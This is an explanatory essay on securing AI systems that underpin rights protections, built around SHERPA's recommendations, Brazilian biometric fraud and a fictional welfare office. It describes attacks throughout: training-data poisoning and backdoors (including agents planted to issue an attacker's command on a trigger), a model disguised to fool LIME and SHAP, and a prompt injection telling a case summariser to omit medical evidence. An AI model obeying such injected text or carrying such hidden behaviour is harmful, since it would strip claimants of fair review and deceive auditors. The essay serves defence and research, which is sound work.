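# Technical measures for securing the AI systems on which ethical and human rights protections depend

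## Why protections for rights depend on secure AI systems

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with attacks on software built with machine learning, which learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It matters for human rights because public bodies and companies now build many rights protections into such software. A rights protection is a feature or procedure in or around an AI system that serves a human right or an ethical requirement, such as a check that a credit model treats men and women alike, or human review of the system's decisions. A security measure is a technical step that prevents, detects, limits or repairs the effects of an attack.

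In Brazil, an attack on facial recognition software cost people money to which they were legally entitled. Brazilians reach federal services online through a single login, Gov.br, which can ask for a selfie. *Prova de vida e biometria nos bancos* (Exame, 2026) explains that the software maps points on the face, such as the distance between the eyes, and confirms the person's identity if the map is similar enough to a photograph in official databases. A further check, liveness detection, is meant to establish that a real person is in front of the camera. In May 2025 the Federal Police launched an operation against a group that had broken into about 3,000 accounts using deepfakes (synthetic video of a real person), simulated videos and hyper-realistic masks, according to the newspaper column *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil* (Souza Júnior, 2025). The fake faces also defeated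 liveness detection by blinking, smiling and turning on cue. The group then took money due to the real beneficiaries and obtained loans under the false identities in the benefits agency's app, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025).

The beneficiaries were still legally entitled to the money after the attack, but they lost it because a program accepted fakes of their faces as real.

### SHERPA's argument

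SHERPA, a research project that the European Union funded from 2018 to 2021, published a short page of recommendations called *Security*. It starts from the premise that most safeguards meant to keep AI ethical and respectful of human rights work only while the underlying technical systems keep their integrity and remain reliable. Those systems may have vulnerabilities, and they face novel attacks, so *Security* describes technical security as a "necessary condition" for their robustness and reliability and an "enabler" of the safeguards.

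The SHERPA project had 11 partners from six European countries and was coordinated by Bernd Stahl of De Montfort University, according to its *Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems (SIS)* (2021). It looked beyond security, using case studies, scenarios, interviews and a large online survey to study how AI and big data affect human rights. But security and human rights were paired from the start in the funding call, whose title CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, gives as a European perspective on information technology "focusing on security and human rights aspects". The technical partner was the Finnish security company F-Secure. In *Security Issues, Dangers, And Implications of Smart Information Systems*, F-Secure says it explained machine learning to the other partners, studied how developers build such systems incorrectly and how attackers exploit them,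 and aimed to propose technical solutions to some of the ethical concerns.

Three F-Secure employees wrote the project's main technical study of the problem, Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, subtitled *Technical Options and Interventions*. They found support in the remarks of Juhan Lepassaar, head of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, who had counted 84 initiatives on ethical principles for AI and no concrete cybersecurity framework to go with them. The study ends in four recommendations, which SHERPA later adopted for AI systems in general:

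1. Analyse the threats. Different systems, and different attacks on them, often need different defences. The usual tool is a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can reach.
2. Examine the assumptions about training data. A defence may take for granted that all customers' data look roughly alike. Where the pattern differs from one customer to the next (statisticians call such data non-i.i.d.), an honest but unusual customer can look like an attacker.
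3. Monitor inputs in real time where an attack could do substantial harm, because good design alone often cannot keep a system dependable.
4. Consider a managed monitoring service, in practice a team of analysts who examine the alerts, where the automatic detector is not precise enough. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks.

The final recommendation is broader than the evidence behind it. In October 2020 Marchal and colleagues addressed the advice to people who run models "trained in the distributed online fashion", models that many parties train together and update continually, because that was what they had tested. An earlier SHERPA version of the recommendation covered machine learning models generally. The final wording covers all "AI-powered systems" and replaces the study's "poisoned inputs" with "malicious inputs". Analysing threats and questioning assumptions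 about data are good practice for almost any system, so the wider wording does no harm there. It is harder to justify for monitoring, because one experiment with one kind of detector cannot establish how well monitoring works for a chatbot or a face matcher.

There is now much stronger evidence that attackers can reach these systems. Marchal and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that knowledge of practical attacks on widely deployed machine learning systems was "close to non-existent", and researchers had mostly laboratory demonstrations. The Gov.br attack affected a national system in daily use and had thousands of victims.

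### Systems that contain a protection and systems that are one

SHERPA's argument covers two different situations. In one, the protections are part of a system that would be used even without them. A bank's lending model, for example, may include a fairness check and a feature that explains refusals. An attacker can disable these protections and leave the rest of the system working. If someone tampers with the explanation feature, the bank keeps lending at the usual rate and has little reason to look for a fault, while refused applicants receive false reasons and base their appeals on them.

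Some AI systems are themselves the protection, such as filters against abusive messages, fraud detectors and intrusion detectors. Another is the face recognition check that Brazil made compulsory for unlocking benefits and taking out payroll loans. According to a document of the Senado Federal, Brazil's upper house, a joint ordinance of 2025 introduced the requirement, and the state data company Dataprev sets the minimum technical standard. Systems like this attract attacks because they control access to money. They can also do harm by letting an impostor through or by turning the rightful owner away.

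An Australian voice check had a similar weakness. In March 2023 a Guardian journalist got into his own account at Centrelink, the welfare agency, using AI-generated audio of his voice and his customer reference number. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 523*. Nobody lost money in this test, but Cyber Daily reported that 3.8 million Centrelink customers had used the voice check by then. *Major security threat in government voice recognition*, published by YourLifeChoices, reports that Hank Jongen of Services Australia, the department responsible, called voice recognition a "highly secure authentication method" and added that staff apply further tests when they see something unusual in how a customer uses the system. His second point is the stronger one, because a voice check that a free tool can fool may still be tolerable if other checks detect the impostor. The journalist's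 test gives some reason to doubt that they did.

Marchal and colleagues experimented on an intrusion detector, which is itself a protection. They did not attack a fairness check or an explanation. Applying the same reasoning to protections inside other systems is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because a fairness check computed from falsified records will give a false result however well its designers chose the formula.

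### What an attack can break

Security specialists sort the damage by three properties: integrity, confidentiality and availability. Integrity means that data and software remain as authorised people left them and that the results can be trusted. Equal treatment depends on integrity, since a tampered model may sort people by a criterion that nobody approved. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, and privacy depends on it. O Dia reported in *INSS confirma vazamento de dados do Dataprev com acesso indevido* (2026) that Brazil's benefits agency, INSS, confirmed in May 2026 improper access at Dataprev to the taxpayer numbers of 50,000 living people. Availability means that the system works when somebody needs it. A right of appeal with a deadline depends on availability, because a claimant who cannot open the appeals portal on the last day loses the chance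 to appeal.

SHERPA's argument depends on integrity, reliability and confidentiality. SHERPA mentions only the first two, although model inversion, one of the attacks it cites, is an attack on confidentiality. One successful attack may also break several of these properties at once. On Gov.br, a wrong match (a failure of integrity) let the intruders control the account and see the owner's personal records (a failure of confidentiality).

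An imaginary benefits office can illustrate the attacks specific to machine learning. The office uses one model to pick claims for fraud investigation, a language model to summarise case files and a face matcher at login.

Poisoning is tampering with training data or model updates so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, somebody with access to the office's past cases could mark honest claims from one district as fraudulent, and the next version of the model would direct investigators to that district. A backdoor is a fault planted by poisoning that appears only on inputs the attacker chose. The fraud model might approve every claim that names a certain employer and treat all others correctly, so ordinary testing would not reveal the fault.

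Evasion changes the input to a trained model, without altering the model itself, so that it makes a wrong decision. The masks and deepfakes used in Brazil are examples. Prompt injection places text in material that a language model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. For example, a letter in a case file could include a sentence telling the model that summarises the file to omit the medical evidence. An official who relied on the summary would then review the case without seeing that evidence, and the claimant would not receive a meaningful human review.

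In the remaining two attacks, the attacker seeks information about people. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to work out whether a person's record was in its training data. If the office trained a model only on people it had once investigated, anyone who establishes that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour was investigated. Model inversion reconstructs personal attributes or training data from a model's outputs, for instance a recognisable likeness of a claimant from the face matcher's responses.

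Any of these can be an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to defeat. The group behind the blinking deepfakes, for example, supplied the movements that liveness detection looks for when it screens out still photographs and other fakes. Success against attackers who did not know about a defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence is secure.

### Necessary but not sufficient

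A condition is necessary if the protection cannot hold without it, and sufficient if the protection holds whenever the condition is met. SHERPA claims only that security is necessary, and even this needs qualifying. An insecure fairness check works perfectly well if nobody attacks it, but it isn't dependable, because it lasts only until somebody has a reason to break it, and the person it protects has no say in when that happens. Some protections also sit outside the software, such as a counter where a claimant can show her papers to an official, and these can survive a complete failure of the AI system. SHERPA allows for this with the word "most". Its earlier version made security a necessary condition for the safeguards themselves. The final version makes the weaker, more accurate claim that security is necessary for reliable systems and is an enabler of safeguards.

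Securing an AI system is not enough to protect people's rights. *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad* (Schmidt and Coelho, 2026) describes a public high school in the Brazilian state of Paraná where the teacher photographs the class with a phone and an algorithm on a cloud server compares each pupil's face with a biometric database. Better encryption would keep strangers away from the pictures, but the system would still put the children under surveillance. Security also does not prevent discrimination, because protecting a face matcher from tampering does not correct errors in its design. The rights group Coding Rights feared that face-matching software run by Serpro, a federal data agency, would work less well for transgender people, and alleged that Serpro had refused to disclose its error rates, according to Biometric Update's *Rights group says there's no transparency in face biometrics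 use*.

A harder objection is that security measures themselves burden the rights they are meant to protect. Exame found that face checks fail in poor light and on old phones, and more often when the stored photograph is five or ten years old. These failures most affect people who are old or poor, who are also the most likely to need benefits. Applicants for a pension or certain other benefits who have no biometric record must obtain one within 30 days, or the agency treats their claim as withdrawn. Attack detectors can make the same kind of mistake. SHERPA's own detector flagged legitimate computers merely because they behaved unusually.

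Each security measure should be judged both by how far it reduces successful attacks and by how much it burdens the people it is meant to protect. No formula can weigh these effects against each other, because money saved from fraud and a lapsed pension claim have no common unit and usually affect different people. But an agency cannot defend a check by its fraud figures alone if it has never counted the rightful claimants whom the check turned away. If another measure stops as many attacks while rejecting fewer honest people, the more burdensome one is no longer justified. Human rights law generally treats restrictions in a similar way.

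Brazil's rules show some of this weighing. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *INSS alerta para golpes que usam informação falsa sobre biometria* (2026), the biometric requirement applies only to new claims made since 21 November 2025 and exempts people over 80, refugees, those whose health keeps them from travelling for more than 30 days, and claims for maternity pay and incapacity benefits. These exemptions weaken security, since the agency must establish identity in those cases by some other means. The check has not ended the fraud. Jornal de Brasília's *Fraude no INSS usa idosos como dublês de biometria* (2026) reported that in October 2026 investigators described an R$86 million scheme that used elderly people's faces and fingerprints to create "biometric doubles". That sum does not show how many other attempts the check stopped, and without that number the check's benefits can be only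 partly assessed.

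## Listing the protections and the attacks that could undo them

Security teams usually begin a threat analysis, the first of SHERPA's four recommendations, with the organisation's assets. OWASP's *General controls*, a free guide from a non-profit group that works on software security, lists twelve kinds of asset for AI, among them training data, the model's parameters (the numbers it has learned), its documentation and its outputs. The list has no entry for the official who reviews a decision, or for the letter that explains it to the person concerned. If the aim is to secure people's rights, the analysis has to start from the protections:

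1. List each rights protection, including those that staff carry out by hand.
2. Name the data, model, log or person that the protection relies on.
3. Ask who would gain from defeating it.
4. Name the attack they would use.
5. State which right the attack harms and who bears the harm.
6. Rank the entries by severity (how badly one person suffers), reach (how many people suffer), reversibility (whether anyone can put it right) and likelihood.
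7. Give each entry a security measure and an owner, a named person who answers for it.

Much of this is established practice in some field. OWASP recommends a similar sequence for security and privacy: describe the system and its surroundings, identify concerns and risks, then choose controls. *A security self-assessment questionnaire for machine learning-based systems* (Patel, 2021) covers possible attacks at five stages of a model's life: design, data collection, training, deployment and daily use. The steps about rights come from human rights impact assessment, which the law now requires for some AI systems. In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) proposed to the Council of Europe that project teams identify the rights at stake and judge the severity of possible harms together with the people affected. They found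 no clear precedent for combining that kind of assessment with technical safeguards.

### A fictional welfare office

The imaginary benefits office described earlier can serve as a worked example, with fictional figures. This welfare office handles 40,000 claims a year. A model that learned from the outcomes of past investigations gives each claim a score, and the 2,000 claims with the highest scores go forward for investigation. If a reviewing official agrees, the office suspends payment until the investigation ends, so a wrongly selected claimant may go weeks without money for rent. The office has five protections:

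- **Fairness check.** Each month a program compares how often the model selects foreign-born and native-born claimants. It alerts staff if the lower rate is less than four-fifths of the higher.
- **Confidential records.** Only staff working on a claim may open its file, which contains medical letters and a home address.
- **Explanations.** A letter tells each selected claimant which three factors contributed most to the score.
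- **Human review.** An official considers the file before payment stops, with the help of a summary written by a language model.
- **Decision log.** The office records each score, the version of the model, the official's decision and the time.

The fairness check relies on more than the training data. Suppose 10,000 claimants were born abroad and 30,000 were not, and the model selects 5% of each group. Someone then tampers with the training data, and the next version of the model selects 700 foreign-born and 1,300 native-born claimants. Investigators still receive 2,000 cases, so they have no reason to suspect anything. But the selection rates are now 7% and 4.3%. The lower rate is 0.62 times the higher, so the program alerts staff.

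A small edit to the program, changing which outcome it counts, would prevent that alert. The four-fifths threshold comes from a US rule on employment discrimination. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) gives the rule's usual form, which compares how often each group gets the *favourable* outcome. Here that outcome is being left alone. The tampered model leaves alone 93% of foreign-born claimants and 95.7% of native-born claimants, a ratio of 0.97, so it would pass. A well-meaning engineer might make this edit as a correction. The choice of which outcome to count therefore belongs on the list of things the check relies on, along with the training data, the record of each claimant's country of birth, and the person who reads the alerts.

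Several people could gain from defeating the check. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, describe attackers who profit from biased decisions, for instance on loans, and others who make a government agency's model unfair in order to discredit it. The second motive is easy to overlook because the attacker may have nothing against the group that suffers. An opponent of the welfare office's model could try to get it withdrawn by making it discriminate, and foreign-born claimants would lose their payments in the meantime. Solans and colleagues add an insider, a developer who selects training data to disadvantage a group. The office itself may also gain if it wants to keep using a discriminatory model that saves money, so a threat model would be incomplete if it included the operator only as a victim.

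### Attacks on fairness

Two experiments from 2020 showed that an attack can make a model less fair without making it noticeably less accurate. Most operators measure accuracy, but they cannot rely on it to detect every attack on fairness.

Solans and colleagues added specially made false records to the training data of simple classifiers, programs that sort cases into two groups. They tested the attack on 2,000 artificial people and on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, from which the classifier predicts whether a person will be rearrested within two years of release. The false records widened the gap between groups in every setting and affected accuracy less. The attack also worked when the attacker could not see the model and practised on a substitute, although accuracy then fell sharply once the false records exceeded about 20%, which could reveal the attack.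 The attack had less effect on decision trees and random forests, which reach a decision through chains of yes-or-no questions.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested two attacks on COMPAS and on datasets about German loan applicants and drug use, with gender as the protected characteristic. One attack added false records that closely resembled those of real people of the same gender but had the opposite outcome. The other made the model's decisions depend on gender as strongly as possible. Both groups of researchers also ran an older attack designed only to reduce accuracy, which did far less damage to fairness. A defence that catches a fall in accuracy may therefore miss an attack on fairness.

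The experiments are now six years old and used small models, but later work gives clearer numbers. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, reran the first of Mehrabi and colleagues' attacks, adding as many false records as there were real ones. On COMPAS, with logistic regression, a standard statistical model, the version chosen to preserve accuracy lowered it by only 0.3 percentage points. The gap between the rates at which men and women received the favourable prediction grew by 15.5 points. Chan and Tong's own attack widened that gap by 76.8 points but reduced accuracy by 28.1 points. Across their twelve combinations of model and dataset, accuracy fell by between 4 and 42 points with this proportion of false records. Ordinary testing should catch a fall of 28 points, so the older, weaker attack is more worrying for an operator that does not measure fairness. A contractor who supplies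 the data could double the size of a training set, though few outsiders could.

An attacker can also falsify the scores from which the office calculates fairness, without changing the model. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes an attacker with access to where a system stores or reports its scores. The attacker swaps scores between people, so the overall set of scores stays the same. On a dataset of 520 patients, a model's rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 0.47. After the strongest attack, the measured difference was −0.01, and SHAP, a popular explanation tool, attributed almost no influence to gender.

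Khan and Khan call the attack stealthy, but their results include changes that a careful auditor could find. A second measure, which compares the groups' error rates, moved from nearly equal (0.03) to clearly unequal (−0.26). On a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, five of the six attack settings made the difference larger than the original −0.06. The welfare office would be safer if it calculated several fairness measures and took the scores directly from the model rather than from a report.

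### Attacks on explanations

Tools such as LIME and SHAP could supply the three factors in the welfare office's letters. They make many altered copies of a claimant's record, run the model on the copies and estimate which changes affected the result. Many of these copies don't resemble any real person. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest operator can exploit this with a model that discriminates when given real people's records but not when given the copies. The explanation is based on the model's results for the copies, so it doesn't reveal the discrimination.

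To test the idea, Slack and colleagues built models that based their decisions only on race or gender, using data on 6,172 Florida defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. LIME ranked a harmless-looking factor as most important for every test case in the two American datasets and for 91% of the German ones. SHAP was harder to fool. With one decoy factor, the disguise kept race or gender out of first place in 84% to 100% of cases, but with two decoys it did so in only 67% and 71% of cases in the American datasets. The disguise also made the models depart from the intended discrimination in 9% to 25% of cases. A disguise made for LIME failed against SHAP, so auditors gain some advantage by not announcing their tool in advance.

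A true explanation can also mislead. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for the decision to change, and often several such explanations are correct. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) discusses evidence that an operator can often choose one that leaves out sensitive characteristics. The welfare office could truthfully tell a claimant that it would not have selected her if she had reported her income monthly, without mentioning that it also would not have selected her if she had been born in the country. She would then not know that she had grounds for a discrimination complaint.

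Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose a test called AXE that uses real records instead of artificial copies. An explanation scores well if the factors it lists are enough to predict the model's decision from its decisions on similar people. They report that, in their own experiments on data in tables, AXE always detected the kind of disguise Slack and colleagues built. AXE also assumes that the recorded decisions are genuine, so it probably would not expose swapped scores like those in Khan and Khan's experiment.

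Better tests will not fully solve the problem. According to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), researchers have proved that an operator can make an unfair model look fair, even when outsiders can see all its predictions, if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model. The welfare office should therefore not use its explanation letters as evidence that it treats people equally.

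### How common real attacks are

All of these are laboratory results, so an analyst still has to decide how likely each attack is. According to Global Security Mag's *If AI could feel, it would fear cyber attacks from people*, an early study by the SHERPA consortium found that attacks on AI systems were already happening, were hard to identify and might be far more common than people understood. Within about a year, in 2020, SHERPA's Marchal and colleagues remarked that researchers knew almost nothing about practical attacks. Both can be true despite the apparent contradiction, since attacks that are hard to identify leave few documented cases.

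Apruzzese and colleagues argued in 2022 that real attackers use simpler methods than the ones researchers study. *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, a review for the UK government by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues, supports their criticism of the research. It covers 323 academic papers published up to the end of 2023. The attacker knew everything about the model in 60% of them and could easily interfere with its training in 25%, and the reviewers called these assumptions unrealistic. They found no evaluation of a defence in real-world conditions. The criticism about unrealistic attackers also applies to the fairness experiments, because Chan and Tong's attacker has the whole training dataset.

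The Brazilian incidents of 2025 and 2026 fit Apruzzese and colleagues' argument well. The intruders used masks, deepfakes, other people's fingerprints and improper access to a database, and press reports don't mention anyone analysing the mathematics of the face matcher. None of the incidents involved a fairness check or an explanation.

That absence is weak evidence that nobody attacks fairness or explanations. People notice when money disappears from their accounts, and the police investigate. A claimant whom the welfare office selects because of poisoned data receives the same letter as everybody else and cannot tell that anything is wrong. Incident records will therefore contain more thefts than quiet distortions, whatever the true proportions. The records don't show that quiet distortions are common either.

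Where there is no data on how often an attack occurs, the analyst can ask how much access and skill it needs and what the attacker would gain. In the welfare office, investigators record whether each claim was fraudulent, and the next model learns from those records. An investigator who is harsher on foreign-born claimants can poison the model just by filling in the usual form, without any mathematics or a stolen password. Solans and colleagues make a related point that people who label data carelessly can do similar damage unintentionally. Sophisticated poisoning by an outsider may be very unlikely while the crude version by an insider is quite plausible, so the analyst should rate them separately.

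### Ranking the attacks

The welfare office sorts risks first by severity and reversibility, then uses reach and likelihood to order those that are otherwise close. The common method of scoring each factor from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores can give a catastrophe for one person the same rank as a minor nuisance for thousands. The ratings below are judgements about the fictional case, not measurements.

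| Rank and protection | Relies on | Who would gain | Attack | Right harmed and who bears the harm | Severity; reversibility; reach; likelihood | First measure and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confidential records | Database, staff accounts, copies used for training | Data sellers, loan fraudsters, a violent former partner | Misuse of a staff account; membership inference | Privacy and safety; anyone on file | Very high; irreversible; up to 40,000; high | Limit each account to current cases; head of IT |
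| 2. Decision log | Storage, administrator accounts | An intruder or official hiding misconduct | Changing or deleting entries | Effective appeal; claimants who challenge a decision | High; irreversible without a copy; one person to all appellants; medium | Keep a copy that administrators cannot alter; head of internal audit |
| 3. Human review | Case file, summary, the official's time | Someone in a dispute with the claimant | Prompt injection in a letter sent to the office | Fair hearing; the claimant | High; partly reversible; up to 2,000 a year; high | Read the original documents before stopping payment; head of review |
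| 4. Fairness check | Past outcomes, country of birth, scores, settings | A prejudiced insider, an opponent of the model, the office | Poisoning; swapped scores; edited settings | Equal treatment; about 200 extra foreign-born claimants | High; partly reversible; about 200 a year; medium | Recalculate from original scores and outcomes; equality officer |
| 5. Explanations | Model, explanation tool, letter template | An office or supplier defending its model | Disguised model; selective reasons | Reasons and appeal; selected claimants | Medium; partly reversible; up to 2,000 a year; low to medium | Test stated reasons against real past cases; head of appeals |

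Some of these rankings are debatable. Back pay can make up for a wrongly stopped benefit but does not undo an eviction, so failures of human review are arguably as irreversible as lost log entries. The log should still rank high because the office needs it to repair other damage. Without the original scores and decisions, nobody could work out which 200 claimants the tampered model had singled out. The table does not name the team that built the model as an owner, because that team would have to report its own failures.

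### Harms that an analysis can miss

Deliberate attacks on fairness fall between two specialisms, fairness research and AI security. Solans and colleagues observed that most fairness methods assume a well-meaning developer. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues limited their review to malicious attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and excluded bias and explainability. That is a reasonable way to keep a large review manageable, but an office that used the same scope for its own threat analysis could secure the model thoroughly and never ask whether someone might turn it against a particular group.

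The wording of a questionnaire can have a similar effect. Patel's includes a question about the damage an attack could do to the business, its users and society, which is broader than many security checklists. But the users in the welfare office are officials, so an analyst could fill in the "users" line without thinking of claimants, who never use the model. Patel recommends that senior managers or experts in law or risk answer this part, and they may not know what three weeks without rent money means to a claimant. OWASP tells organisations to consider harm done by AI, such as unfairness, as well as attacks on it. Leslie and colleagues propose asking the people affected, but neither Patel's document nor OWASP's guarantees that anyone will. The welfare office could show its draft table to claimants and to the advisers who help them appeal.

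An analyst who considers only the operator can also recommend harmful measures. If worried about fraud, the analyst might notice that explanation letters help dishonest applicants learn what the model checks for, and propose shortening them to a single sentence. This would reduce one risk to the office but take away what honest claimants need to appeal. If the letters have their own row in the table, the head of appeals can object before the office shortens them, and the office can consider alternatives, such as giving full reasons only after it has selected a claim.

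## Protecting training data and bought-in models from tampering

Poisoning happens before a model makes its first decision, so the welfare office has to guard against it while collecting data, training models and buying software. The office trains its own fraud model and can apply the measures below to it directly. It buys the language model that summarises case files and cannot see most of the text that model was trained on, so for that model it depends largely on what the supplier did and is willing to disclose.

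### Provenance, access and signatures

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. For each past case, the office would note the investigator, the date, the supporting documents and any later corrections. This record limits the damage from a source that turns out to be bad. If one investigator falsified outcomes, the office can remove her cases from the training data and keep everyone else's. Provenance doesn't block poisoning, however, and it doesn't help when nobody suspects the source.

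The office can ask the language model's supplier which collections of text it trained the model on. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that where this text comes from matters for the security of any agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools) built on the model, because later training on clean data may not remove the effects of poisoned text.

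Restricting who can change the data stops other attacks. For example, investigators might be able to enter outcomes only for their own cases, and need a colleague's approval to correct a closed one. The engineer who trains the model would be unable to edit outcomes. An intruder with one stolen password could then falsify a few cases but not the whole archive.

These limits do not stop the prejudiced investigator described earlier, because her job is to record outcomes. F-Secure's *Mitigations Against Adversarial Attacks*, written for SHERPA, recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group can supply. If 20 investigators share the year's 2,000 cases equally, each records 5% of the outcomes. A cap keeps her share from growing, but only a second opinion on a sample of her cases is likely to reveal the prejudice.

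The office also needs to know that nobody altered the data after approval. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. The office can compute the hash when it approves a dataset and again just before training, then check that the two match. But an intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace a hash stored beside it. A digital signature prevents the intruder from passing off the new hash as the original, because the signer produces the signature from the hash with a secret key that the intruder doesn't have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

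A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed exactly this file, but not that the content is good. A supplier who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned web pages will sign it in good faith, and the signature will be valid. The signature will also be valid if the office signs a dataset on Friday that contains false outcomes from Tuesday. Signing protects against tampering between signature and use, such as someone swapping a model file during download, but not against anything that went wrong earlier. It also fails if a thief obtains the secret key.

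Bought-in model files can also be tampered with. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model file, which can run as soon as someone loads the model, from a backdoor, which exists only in the model's parameters. Malware scanners can therefore find the code but not the backdoor.

### Filtering and the 250-document result

Filtering removes suspicious or low-quality records before training, and deduplication removes copies. Together they stop crude poisoning, such as one false record repeated a thousand times. They are much less effective against varied poisoned records that look normal.

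Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated what happens to planted text when developers prepare web pages for training. Rule-based filters let through 28.8% of the affected pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder. Together the filters removed 94.5% of the affected pages, and deduplication made no difference. The same filters removed almost as large a share of pages with ordinary comments, 92.8%. They selected for readable English, which a poisoner can also write.

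Filters that look for unusual records have also performed poorly. In an image experiment in *Witches' Brew* (2020), a filter set to remove 10% of the images took out 248 poisoned and 252 clean ones. Random removal would have taken out 200 poisoned and 300 clean images.

How good a filter has to be depends on how much poison an attack needs. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, so a larger dataset would require more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more clean text. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour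 that is easy to measure.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required the same percentage of poisoned text at every size, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

Filtering is much harder when the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Suppose 1,000 poisoned documents reach the filter. To leave no more than 100, the number that failed in the experiment, it must catch 90% of them. If 10,000 arrive, it must catch 99%. Adding clean text does not lower either requirement, but it does add false alarms. The largest model's training data is equivalent to about 155 million documents of the same average length as the poisoned ones. A filter that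 wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce about 1.55 million false alarms. If it also caught 900 poisoned documents, only about one in every 1,700 flagged documents would be poisoned. There would be too many to read, so the developer would have to discard all the flagged documents or accept the risk.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a task. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. When an office adapts a bought-in model with its own files, a small, carefully chosen dataset may therefore be unsafe even if most of it is clean.

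Souly and colleagues studied only a narrow set of simple behaviours and did not test whether the backdoors survive the full training that turns a language model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that defenders have some advantage, because the attacker must poison the data first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model.

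Hu and colleagues addressed some of these questions a year later. They poisoned the first stage of training, used clean data for the rest and turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, their 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests containing an ordinary-looking trigger. With a rare trigger, the figure was 10.5%, falling to 1.4% in a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the behaviour they want to plant, and 250 is not a general threshold below which a dataset is safe.

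It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. The attack by Hu and colleagues was stronger on larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, then trained the models further on clean data. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% remained in one with 709 million. The two teams planted different behaviours, and both used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

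### Trusted tests, backdoor inspection and clean copies

Some poisoned data will get past any filter, so the office also has to test the finished model. For this it needs cases with reliable outcomes that it never uses for training. It could draw 500 claims at random and have two officials independently judge each one using the original documents, without suspending payment. Past investigations are a poor source of test cases because the same investigators recorded them and they cover only claims that somebody had already selected.

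F-Secure also recommends comparing each new model with the previous one and inspecting the training data if the results change more than expected. This comparison doesn't require verified outcomes, so the office can run both models on all of last year's 40,000 claims. In the earlier example, poisoning raised the number of foreign-born claimants selected from 500 to 700, which would be obvious. The random sample of 500 claims would include about 125 foreign-born claimants, and the same poisoning would raise the number selected from about six to nine, which could easily be due to chance.

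Tests and comparisons catch poisoning that changes many decisions. An attacker who shifts the model slightly with each update could escape a comparison with the previous version, so the office should also compare it with a much older one. Backdoors are harder to find because ordinary test cases don't contain the trigger. After the first stage of training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored about the same on general tests as the clean model, averaging 58.5% against 58.3%.

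Backdoor inspection therefore searches for the trigger. Microsoft's scanner relies on three observations about language models with backdoors:

- They tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and the right prompts can make them repeat fragments.
- A trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and often makes the output much less varied.
- Incomplete or slightly altered versions of the trigger often work too, so the inspector need not find the exact phrase.

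The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious strings, scores them for these signs and lists the most likely triggers. It needs no retraining and no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it identified 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors gave a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, though, even a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

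Microsoft warns that the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code, and may miss some kinds of backdoor. The scanner also needs the model's files, so an office that uses a language model over the internet cannot run it, but could require the supplier to do so and share the results. The scanner does not apply to the office's fraud model, which works on tables of figures.

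An inspection can be useful even if it doesn't find a working trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested another method on a model with a known backdoor triggered by a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them activated the backdoor. A buyer who saw such a list would have good reason to question the supplier or choose another model.

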